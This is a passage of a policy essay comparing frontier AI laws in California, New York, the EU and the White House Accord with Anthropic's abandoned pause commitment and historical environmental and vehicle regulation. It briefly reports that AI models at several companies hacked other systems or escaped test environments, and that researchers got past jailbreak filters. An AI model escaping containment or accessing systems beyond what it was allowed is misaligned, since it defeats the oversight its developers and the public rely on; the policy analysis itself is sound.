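None of these duties limits how much risk may remain. A company could satisfy them with a framework that tolerated a one-in-ten yearly chance of catastrophe, if it described its approach honestly and followed it. But the company must "comply with" its framework, so if it promises there to hold back a model that fails a certain test, releasing that model breaks the law. It can still release the model legally if it first weakens the framework and publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic therefore reduced what California could hold it to when it gave up its pause commitment.

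SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in two other ways that have since become more important. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 treats a theft as a critical safety incident only once it results in death or injury. SB 1047 would also have barred a company from using an unreasonably dangerous model internally. SB 53 requires only that the company describe how it manages that risk and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments. SB 53 is as strict as Anthropic's 2023 policy on one point. It excludes dangers from information that is already public, but not if the only other source is another AI model, so a developer cannot disregard a danger because a rival's model offers the same help.

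Newsom's concern about which models SB 1047 covered does not explain why California dropped the prohibition on release. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenue. The duties changed most. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described transparency as the bill's means of ensuring safety.

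### New York

New York's legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, in June 2025. As passed, the act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from an AI acting on its own. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that the prohibition would have forced companies to follow their own policies, because a company could not have released a model if its tests showed an unreasonable risk.

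Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53, with minimal changes, as Issie Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Her proposal had no prohibition on release and capped fines at $1 million. It also defined large developers by revenue instead of spending on computing, which would have exempted a start-up that had built a powerful model but sold little. When she signed the act, Hochul issued a memorandum objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

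AI companies and start-ups had been asking for a law closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Trade groups such as NetChoice had lobbied against the bill, and a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement attacking its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources thought the fund had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that donations influence her decisions, and Bores himself had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. We can therefore only guess how this well-documented pressure affected Hochul. According to Lapowsky's sources, her proposal went beyond what New York's own technology lobby wanted.

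Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Legislative leaders won back some of what she had wanted to remove, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. The department can write further rules, so New York may still require more of developers than California does. But Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the final version drops the prohibition on release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* found that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

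### The European Union

The European Union postponed the duties in its AI Act of 2024 but did not remove them. The act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider must reduce a system's risks to an acceptable level, and must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. The act leaves most technical detail to European standards bodies, and authorities presume that a company that follows these bodies' standards complies with the law.

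The standards were late. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, arguing that companies could not reasonably be expected to comply before the standards and other guidance were ready. It wanted the duties to start when these were ready, or at a final deadline if they still were not. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. For stand-alone systems, the duties now start on December 2, 2027, rather than August 2, 2026. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys, they start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

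The argument about standards is reasonable but weaker than it seems, because the act never made the standards compulsory. A company could have complied without them, though at greater cost and with less certainty that regulators would agree. Fixed dates at least prevent further delays by the standards bodies from automatically postponing the duties. The postponement also left in place the act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier developers.

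### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. As Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

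- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

The third layer goes further than SB 53, which lets a developer decide how far to involve outsiders. But the accord does not set an acceptable level of risk, so an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended without judging whether they are enough. Only one provision resembles an outcome standard. According to Mascellino, it says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which models did this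 or escaped their test environments, so on that reading those companies agreed to a standard they were not meeting. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes the provision more modestly as a call for systems that can block cyberattacks. She adds that the six companies had already adopted several of the recommended practices.

The accord provides no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that openly ignored the accord would face only criticism, but one that falsely claimed to have set up the four layers might break California's SB 53, which prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment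 in itself, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### What each text demands

| Text | What a developer must achieve | What it must do | May it release a model it cannot show to be safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early 2024 | No fixed result, but lighter duties if it can "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities | Assess the model before training and take further precautions if it cannot exclude them | Yes, with the further precautions |
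| SB 1047, summer 2024 | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | Write and follow a safety protocol | No, unless it has reasonable assurance |
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Take reasonable care, test, publish its protocol, hire an auditor, report incidents | Only if the risk is not unreasonable |
| SB 53, 2025 | No set level of safety | Publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, report incidents | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
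| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place, report incidents | Only if the risk is not unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | No set level of safety | Publish the same framework and reports as in California, report incidents faster | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
| EU duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | A remaining risk that is acceptable | Manage risks, keep records, complete a conformity assessment | No |
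| White House Accord, 2026 | No set level of safety | Set up four layers of controls and audits, voluntarily | Yes |

Under either state's bill, the attorney general would have had to argue in court that a model's risk was unreasonable. The developer would not have had to prove to a regulator before release that the model was safe. This makes "only if the risk is not unreasonable" less strict than it may sound, because a developer that honestly did not know how dangerous its model was might have released it and waited to see whether the state objected.

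### Could anyone have measured compliance?

Supporters of the newer laws argue that nobody could have said what the older duties required. Brookings accepted that it is difficult to find out everything a model can do and that the best methods were still developing. Hochul's complaint about specificity was similar, since a company cannot plan around the word "unreasonable" if no court or regulator has applied it to AI. A published framework is easier to check, because an official can see whether it exists, whether it covers the ten matters and whether the company reported an incident on time. On this view, disclosure also produces the evidence that a stricter law would need. Backers of SB 53 saw it as a critical first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the RAISE Act's sponsors welcomed theirs as "a new floor for AI safety".

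Critics think industry got the law it wanted. The San Francisco Public Press called New York's amendment a wholesale rewrite, more than twice as long as the law it replaced. It saw the amendment as a sign that wealthy industries can get the wording they prefer. Before the compromise, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's other sponsor, had warned against giving in to "Big Tech" bullies. One of Lapowsky's sources feared that SB 53, which "was always meant to be a floor", would become the ceiling. Another saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill, because California already imposed the same duties on the same companies.

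The supporters' argument is strongest against the earliest version of SB 1047, which asked developers to rule out dangerous abilities in advance. It is weaker against the prohibitions on release, because courts routinely decide whether people took reasonable care. Wiener chose that phrase for its familiarity. When a developer's own tests show that a model is dangerous, measurement is not the main problem. Legislators could have kept a narrow rule against releasing such a model, which would have required no new science. SB 53 imposes that rule only on companies that write it into their own frameworks.

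Both legislatures passed a prohibition on release, so the claim that only disclosure could pass also needs qualifying. Each time, the governor would not accept the bill as written. A governor who fears driving away an important industry may be as hard to persuade as a legislature, but that political limit is little evidence of whether developers could have met the standard.

### Congress and the state laws

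Congress could override the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 to block states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The next month, Trump promised an executive order to establish "One Rulebook" for AI, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

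The federal government has meanwhile relied on voluntary review. It examines frontier models under a framework that resulted from a June 2 executive order. The White House had not published the framework by September 9, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others asked Trump to release it, so outsiders could not tell whether it contained any safety standard.

A Senate proposal would go much further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would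 also override state AI laws. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still debating how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

Such a law would bring back much of what California and New York gave up, and would have the government judge a model's safety before release instead of suing afterwards. But if Congress kept the preemption of state laws and weakened the power to block releases, the result could be weaker regulation than the states have now. Unless Congress acts first, SB 53 remains in force and New York's amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

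## The case for lowering a standard to what can be met

People who favour lowering a standard to what developers can meet could defend much of what Anthropic, California and New York did. They argue that an impossible rule protects nobody, because regulators will not enforce it and companies will not shut down to comply with it, whereas a rule that companies can only just meet will change their behaviour. They also think an impossible rule does harm. If officials overlook violations of one rule, companies take related rules less seriously. And if an honest finding would trigger a duty that cannot be met, the people responsible for the finding have a reason not to make it.

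The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a classic version of this argument in *The Morality of Law* (1964), where he listed demanding the impossible among eight ways an attempt to make law can fail. Fuller observed that a good teacher may ask pupils for more than they can do and then sincerely congratulate them on what they managed. But an official enforcing a law that demands the impossible must either punish people for failing, which is unjust, or let them off, which weakens respect for the law.

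Fuller's argument fits AI imperfectly. If a rule forbids a company from releasing a model it cannot show to be safe, the company can comply by not releasing the model. The rule is impossible to follow only if the company cannot hold the model back.

American environmental lawyers applied similar reasoning to the Clean Air Act. John Dwyer, in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), described its strictest mandates as "more symbolic than functional". As Giovinazzo explains in a law review article, critics complained that Congress had set the goal of an environment without risk but had not explained how anyone could reach it. James Henderson and Richard Pearson had written in 1978 about the limits of such "aspirational" commands. Critics who use that word accept that the goals may be worthy but doubt that Congress knew whether they were achievable.

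### How strict rules can lead to too little regulation

In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), the policy analyst John Mendeloff explained how a strict law can protect people less than a milder one. He developed the argument in a 1988 book about OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

An agency that tries to make each standard as strict as the courts will allow must gather enough evidence to defend a very demanding rule, so each rule takes longer and occupies more of its scarce scientific staff. Companies also have more reason to sue. Industry had challenged every major OSHA health rule except a 1977 limit on the chemical acrylonitrile, which did not require firms to do all that was technically feasible. Such an agency therefore issues few rules, and people who expect any new rule to be excessive come to prefer none.

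Politics also limits total spending on safety. Mendeloff thought that many people who would accept spending $1 billion a year to prevent 100 fatal cancers would balk at spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, even though the cost per life is the same. A few very strict rules can therefore use up much of the spending the public will accept.

Regulating one hazard strictly can save far fewer lives than regulating several moderately. If five chemicals each kill 100 workers a year, and deaths fall in proportion to exposure, cutting exposure to one chemical by 95% saves 95 lives a year, while halving exposure to all five saves 250. The broader programme would probably also cost less per life saved, because the last reductions are usually the most expensive. Cutting acrylonitrile from 20 parts per million to 2 cost an average of $3.5 million per cancer death prevented, and Mendeloff thought the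 final step from 3 to 2 had probably cost at least twice that per death.

However, strict rules are not always wasteful. OSHA's asbestos standard cost less than $200,000 per death prevented, and it was expected to prevent almost 90% of the cancer deaths that five of the agency's standards would prevent in total.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein included the same effect in his *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990). But Mendeloff himself conceded that the evidence for it was much weaker than the theory. By 1981 OSHA had regulated only 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding, while the government's research institute had recommended more than 30 limits that OSHA had not addressed. Strictness was only one of several reasons OSHA had regulated so few hazards, since the agency was also young, lacked good staff, and often preferred to wait for better information.

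### Section 112 of the Clean Air Act

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to control especially dangerous pollutants from factories and other fixed sources, is the most instructive case. John Graham's *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985) traces its first fourteen years. The Senate wanted to ban these emissions unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could show that some amount was harmless. The final law instead required the EPA to set limits that provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health", and did not explicitly allow it to consider cost.

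The EPA could follow the instruction to leave an ample margin of safety when a pollutant had a known safe dose. But it took the position that any exposure to a carcinogen adds some risk. On that view, only zero emissions would leave an ample margin, and requiring zero emissions could have closed entire industries.

The law also set a timetable that began when the EPA formally listed a pollutant as hazardous. The agency had 180 days to propose limits and another 180 to make them final. Existing factories then had 90 days to comply, or up to two years with a waiver. Citizens could sue the EPA if it missed its deadlines. Once the EPA listed a carcinogen, it therefore had a year to finish a rule it did not want to write. Graham found that the agency worried excessively about the scientific basis for each listing and indefinitely delayed listing some chemicals that clearly caused cancer.

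When the EPA did regulate carcinogens, it did not apply the law literally. It could not identify a safe level of asbestos but rejected a ban because of the economic consequences and the difficulty of enforcement. For vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, it considered requiring zero emissions but instead required the best available technology. According to Mendeloff, reluctance either to flout the law or to close the industry had delayed that rule by almost three years. An environmental group sued, and the EPA apparently agreed in a settlement to tighten the limits and accept zero as a goal. It had not tightened them when Graham wrote.

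| Period | Pollutants newly listed | Pollutants that first received final limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon and Ford, 1970–1976 | Asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride | The same four |
| Carter, 1977–1980 | Benzene, radionuclides, arsenic | None |
| Reagan, under EPA head Anne Gorsuch, 1981–1983 | None | None |
| Reagan, under EPA head William Ruckelshaus, 1983–1984 | Coke oven emissions | Benzene, for some sources |

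*Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) reports that the EPA set standards for only seven substances in two decades. In the early 1980s, the agency had been studying 37 priority pollutants, which various estimates associated with several hundred to several thousand cancers a year.

Graham blamed the design of the law, but his own history includes evidence against a simple version of that argument. Environmental groups had to sue to get the first final limits, and they could sue because the law was strict and had deadlines. A more flexible law might have produced even fewer rules. The total inaction under Gorsuch was also due in large part to her resistance to regulation, which a milder standard would not have changed.

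In 1987 a federal appeals court made the standard easier to meet. The EPA had withdrawn its plan to tighten the vinyl chloride limits, citing cost and the available technology. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, the majority of a panel of the court first deferred to the EPA, while a dissenting judge argued that the limits "should reflect public health considerations alone". The full court then took a middle course, holding that "safe" does not mean free of risk. The law therefore did not require zero emissions, and the duty the EPA had been avoiding for 17 years was less extreme than it had feared. The agency had to decide on health grounds alone what risk was acceptable, and only then could it consider cost and feasibility in choosing an ample margin of safety.

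Congress rewrote Section 112 in 1990. It named more than 100 pollutants itself and told the EPA to base its first round of limits on technology. In large industries, existing plants must at least match the average of the cleanest 12%. Within eight years of setting such a limit, the EPA must examine the remaining risk and tighten the limit if needed to provide an ample margin of safety. So Congress kept the old standard but let the EPA set the first limits before meeting it. By the mid-2000s the EPA had issued technology-based limits for more than a hundred kinds of industrial source.

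Mendeloff's theory predicts this increase, but when Congress made the limits easier to meet, it also took away the EPA's choice of which pollutants to regulate. Wichers and colleagues stress how much discretion the agency had before 1990, whereas Graham stresses that it had no authority to weigh costs. Both can be right, since the EPA was free to decide whether to list a pollutant but had little freedom once it had listed one. We cannot tell from this case how much the list and deadlines would have achieved on their own. The number of regulated pollutants also does not measure how many cancers the limits prevented.

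Technology-based limits can also reduce the incentive to invent better technology, which is another of Sunstein's paradoxes. If a company invents a better filter, regulators may then require every company, including the inventor, to install it.

The 1990 law resembled a bargain Mendeloff had proposed in 1981, in which regulators would write less strict standards but many more of them. He had expected trouble getting either side to agree. Industry could oppose all new rules, and labour and environmental groups could not be sure the government would keep paying for the additional rules. California made no such trade when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, which demands less of developers and is also narrower.

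### The Delaney clause

The Delaney clause of 1958 prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Laboratories later learned to detect much smaller traces, so the clause came to cover risks too small to measure in 1958. Because it also applied to pesticide residues in processed food, regulators could have to reject a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while an older, more dangerous one stayed in use. A National Academy of Sciences committee called this the "Delaney paradox" in 1987. The EPA tried to make an exception for negligible risks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the clause did not allow one.

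In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and required a "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm. The new standard was looser for carcinogens, but the EPA now had to add up people's exposure from different sources and generally apply an extra tenfold safety margin for children. As with Section 112, Congress combined a more achievable standard with wider protection.

The clause still applies to other additives, and a parallel clause covers food colourings. The US Food and Drug Administration used the parallel clause in January 2025 to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats. Food companies can comply by leaving the dye out, much as an AI company can comply with a ban on release by keeping its model switched off. So a zero-risk rule can remain enforceable for decades if people can do without what it prohibits. It is doubtful that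 the dye ban protects anyone, because the agency did not think the dye caused cancer in people the way it does in rats.

### What an unreachable threshold did inside Anthropic

EPA officials had a reason not to list carcinogens. Holden Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's old safety framework gave the company a similar reason not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross the threshold for helping state weapons programmes or the threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research. People at the company generally understood that crossing either threshold would require Anthropic to protect the models' weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely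 that the effect was similar.

One honest finding could therefore have greatly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes feeling enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments, but he expected it to grow as the models improved.

Karnofsky says the old framework also distorted planning. Staff could gamble on ambitious security projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Anthropic's earlier effort to make its models resist jailbreaks had gone better. That target was hard but achievable, and it gave departments with different priorities a common goal. He compares this to running, where he would go faster trying to beat his own record than the world record.

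The work to prevent jailbreaks only partly succeeded. Outside researchers later got past the filters on biological questions after about 40 hours, and Anthropic fixed the weakness. An achievable standard gives a company a realistic target, but somebody still has to check that the company meets it, as Anthropic's lapse in filtering contractors' chats shows.

Karnofsky also objects to a promise to pause because a company may spend a long time unable to show that its model is safe but also unable to convince outsiders that it is dangerous. Anthropic was in this position over biological weapons. He expects that a company that paused alone at such a time would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

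Karnofsky works for Anthropic and helped to reduce its obligations, so his account is not neutral. But his admission that staff felt pressure to understate danger is more credible because it does not flatter the company. His account also fits the fact that Anthropic was willing to declare its research threshold met in November 2026, once little depended on it. That is only one case, and candour about danger improves safety only if somebody acts on it.

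### Three ways to handle the promise

Williams and Freund compare three choices that Anthropic had:

- It could have kept its promise and paused when it could not provide adequate safeguards. It would then have fallen behind other developers and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research.
- It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when necessary. This would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.
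- It could drop the promise openly, explain why and add other measures, which is what it did.

They prefer the open change, although their first reaction was negative and they accept that it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They already thought the company was unlikely to pause, so they think it gave up less than it appeared to. Their argument is weaker if a promise that a company would probably break still makes it more careful. They partly acknowledge this, noting that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn more public scrutiny while the promise stood.

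The comparison also omits options between the old promise and the new policy, some of which Williams and Freund suggest elsewhere. Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required board approval to release any model above a certain level of capability. It could have met these requirements without slowing much, and outsiders could have checked some of them. The case for lowering a standard to what a company can meet does not justify lowering it further, as Anthropic did when it made its Roadmap goals non-binding even though it had chosen them to be achievable.

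Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should campaign harder for regulation. They write that it seems to be doing less than its own reasoning implies it should.

### The dispute over the broken promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that people relied on Anthropic's promises and that breaking them has made later trust and coordination harder. He cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One senior employee, Evan Hubinger, had publicly told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Another researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, says Anthropic used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary rules when governments were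 more open to binding ones.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He said the framework had played some role in recruitment, and that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgment by making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He questioned whether this had made regulation worse, because the company had hoped its voluntary rules would become law.

Mowshowitz also argues that no court could hold Anthropic to its framework, so the main penalty for breaking a commitment was public anger. Karnofsky cites the reaction to the changes as a reason to avoid rigid commitments in future. Mowshowitz replies that a company that reasons this way removes the only thing that gave its commitments value, and he wants people to describe Anthropic's new undertakings as intentions. He also fears that other companies will now be less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

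The two critics still agree with much of the decision. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule in practice. He wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would.

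Karnofsky points to Anthropic's right to revise the policy and replies that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, or of decisions people based on those promises. He rejects the idea that the change damaged cooperation between companies, because he thinks some of Anthropic's rivals would have treated a pause as a chance to overtake it. He argues that a change at the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal than an early one. He also thinks regulators should know that companies will not keep risks low on their own, even if this makes the companies' recommendations look less serious.

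The critics make the stronger case about what Anthropic led people to believe. Thomas's admission is strong evidence because it came from inside the company. But the critics have not shown that keeping the promise would have made anyone safer, and neither of them really claims this. Their prediction about coordination is plausible but unconfirmed. Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit that his scepticism was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The pause in releases that the company announced in November 2026 could meet that condition if it lasts.

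One of Habryka's recollections also supports lowering standards that no developer can meet. He used to warn people who wanted the United States to beat China to powerful AI that China would steal the model weights. They often replied that Anthropic had committed to security that would prevent this. Habryka had thought all along that such security was out of reach without drastic measures. If he remembers correctly, the commitment led people to base their plans on protection that nobody could provide, and Anthropic would have misled fewer of them by lowering the standard years earlier.

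## The case for keeping the standard binding even if work must stop

Habryka's story can also support the opposite conclusion. If a company cannot protect a model's weights from China, it could withhold the model until it can, instead of lowering its promise. People who would keep an unmeetable standard binding give two separate reasons. Some predict that a firm that must comply or stop selling will develop the technology it needs to comply. Economists call a rule written with this aim a technology-forcing standard. Others think the public is entitled to decide how much danger it will accept, and that an activity should wait if nobody can do it within that limit.

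The limits Congress set on car exhaust in 1970 are the best-known evidence for the prediction. California's bar on new nuclear plants, now fifty years old, shows how long the wait can last.

### The 1970 limits on car exhaust

In December 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut three pollutants from new cars by 90%. The deadline was the 1975 model year for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel), and 1976 for nitrogen oxides. The law let companies use any technology they liked, but the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) reports that it was not clear how anyone would make these cuts in time. Lawmakers knew the technology did not exist yet, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* by MECA, the trade association of companies that make emission controls.

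The law let the EPA suspend the limits for one year if carmakers could not meet them, a provision that Vinsel calls a safety valve in *Establishing the State of the Art*. Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester asked for the extra year, arguing that they could not comply in time. William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, refused, and the companies sued.

In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent back the EPA's decision to refuse carmakers an extra year to meet emissions standards. The EPA had predicted that the technology would be ready, although the National Academy of Sciences had found that it was not yet available. The court ruled that the agency had to show why its forecast was reliable. According to LexPlug's summary of *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the court also thought that wrongly refusing the extra year would do more harm than wrongly granting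 it, because a refusal might force companies to stop selling cars, while an extension would make new cars dirtier for one more model year.

That April, Ruckelshaus granted the suspension but set interim limits. California's were stricter because he wanted carmakers to introduce the catalytic converter there first. The converter uses metals such as platinum to turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers introduced it in their 1975 models, and the three-way converter, which also breaks down nitrogen oxides, followed in 1981.

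Meanwhile, Congress and the EPA kept postponing the deadlines. Congress did so in 1974, during the oil crisis. In 1975 the carmakers asked the EPA for another year. According to the Congressional Record, they argued that they would otherwise have to stop making some models and add to unemployment. The EPA agreed, though the reason it gave was a new concern that converters emitted sulphuric acid. In June President Ford asked Congress to keep the existing limits through 1981 (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). Congress set a new timetable in August 1977, just as the companies were preparing to build 1978 models that they could not legally have sold under the old one.

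| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 law (grams per mile) | Original model year | Interim limit for 1975 models outside California | Model year in which the original limit took effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981, with waivers for some models | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | 1994, phased in over three years | 18 years |

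The 1977 law relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram per mile and kept 0.4 only as a research goal. Congress made 0.4 binding again in 1990.

This history partly supports both sides. The large American carmakers did not meet the limits on time, though Honda had shown the EPA a small car that met the 1975 limits without a converter. But all three limits eventually took effect, and the cuts continued. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues report in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that pollution per mile from new American vehicles has fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967. This happened without Congress closing the industry, though it had to postpone the standard repeatedly.

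### Why carmakers could doubt the threat

Judge Harold Leventhal, who wrote the court's opinion, called the car an "essential pillar" of the American economy and noted that more than a quarter of workers outside farming earned their living from the car industry and its products. He pointed out that the EPA could in theory shut down the industry but would never do so. He also saw that this unwillingness could hurt the most diligent company. Ford seemed to be ahead in the technology. If another large carmaker failed to meet the limits, the government would probably relax them to what that company could manage, and Ford would have paid for equipment that its rivals did not need.

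Yao (1988) used game theory to analyse the carmakers' position in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*. As a simple example, suppose it costs each of two firms $1 billion to develop the technology. If neither has it by the deadline, the regulator postpones the rule and neither firm loses anything. If only one has it, the regulator enforces the rule and the other firm loses $3 billion in sales. The successful firm gains $0.5 billion by winning some of those customers.

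| | Firm B develops the technology | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A develops it** | Both lose $1 billion | A loses $0.5 billion, B loses $3 billion |
| **Firm A does not** | A loses $3 billion, B loses $0.5 billion | Neither loses anything |

A firm that expects its rival to succeed will develop the technology, since losing $1 billion is better than losing $3 billion. But a firm that expects its rival to fail will do nothing, and both firms are better off if they fail together. Raising the penalty from $3 billion to $30 billion would not change this, because neither firm pays it when both fail.

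A bigger reward for success would help. If the successful firm gained $2 billion in extra sales, it would profit by $1 billion whenever its rival failed, so each firm would develop the technology whatever it expected the other to do. Leventhal feared that the regulator would relax the rule even after one firm had met it. The successful firm would then gain nothing, and neither firm would have any reason to try.

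Regulators can also make it harder for firms to fail together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. They settled by accepting a decree that, as Vinsel explains, barred them from sharing pollution-control research, but this left an "information vacuum" while the EPA was trying to find out what was possible. Outsiders also helped, because Honda and the companies that hoped to sell converters had a reason to show that the limits were achievable.

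A smaller penalty may work better than a larger one. The 1970 law allowed a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost, so in practice the fine was a ban. A fine slightly above the cost of complying removes the advantage of breaking the rule, and a regulator can collect it without closing a factory. In 1977 Congress adopted fines of this kind for makers whose heavy trucks missed new limits.

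The EPA could credibly threaten to enforce the 1975 interim limits because carmakers could meet them. The much stricter limits in the law gave carmakers a reason to keep improving afterwards. It is hard to tell how much each set of limits contributed.

David Gerard and Lester Lave studied the case in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005). Their *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007) compares it with the airbag requirement that the US Department of Transportation began pursuing in 1969. The same carmakers faced both mandates. The EPA succeeded in forcing new technology, but airbags did not become compulsory in all new passenger cars until the 1998 model year. Gerard and Lave conclude that the way a regulator carries out such a policy has a pronounced effect on whether new technology appears and spreads, which means that a demanding rule is not enough on its own.

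### California's bar on new nuclear plants

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its Energy Commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" exists for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste, and that the federal government has approved it. Another provision set a similar condition for reprocessing spent fuel. Most of the state's power companies supported the laws, hoping to head off a strict ballot measure that voters then rejected, according to San Diego State University's guide to its *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*.

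The bar soon stopped Sundesert, a $3 billion plant with two 950-megawatt reactors that San Diego Gas & Electric and its partners wanted to build in the desert. In January 1978 the state senate voted 21 to 10 to exempt the plant, but an assembly committee refused because of concerns about waste, and the project ended.

Power companies then challenged the law in court. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but in 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban as an economic measure, accepting that a state may protect itself from the unknown costs of waste that has no disposal site. The Energy Commission has never found that the condition is met, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis of *AB 2647* (2026).

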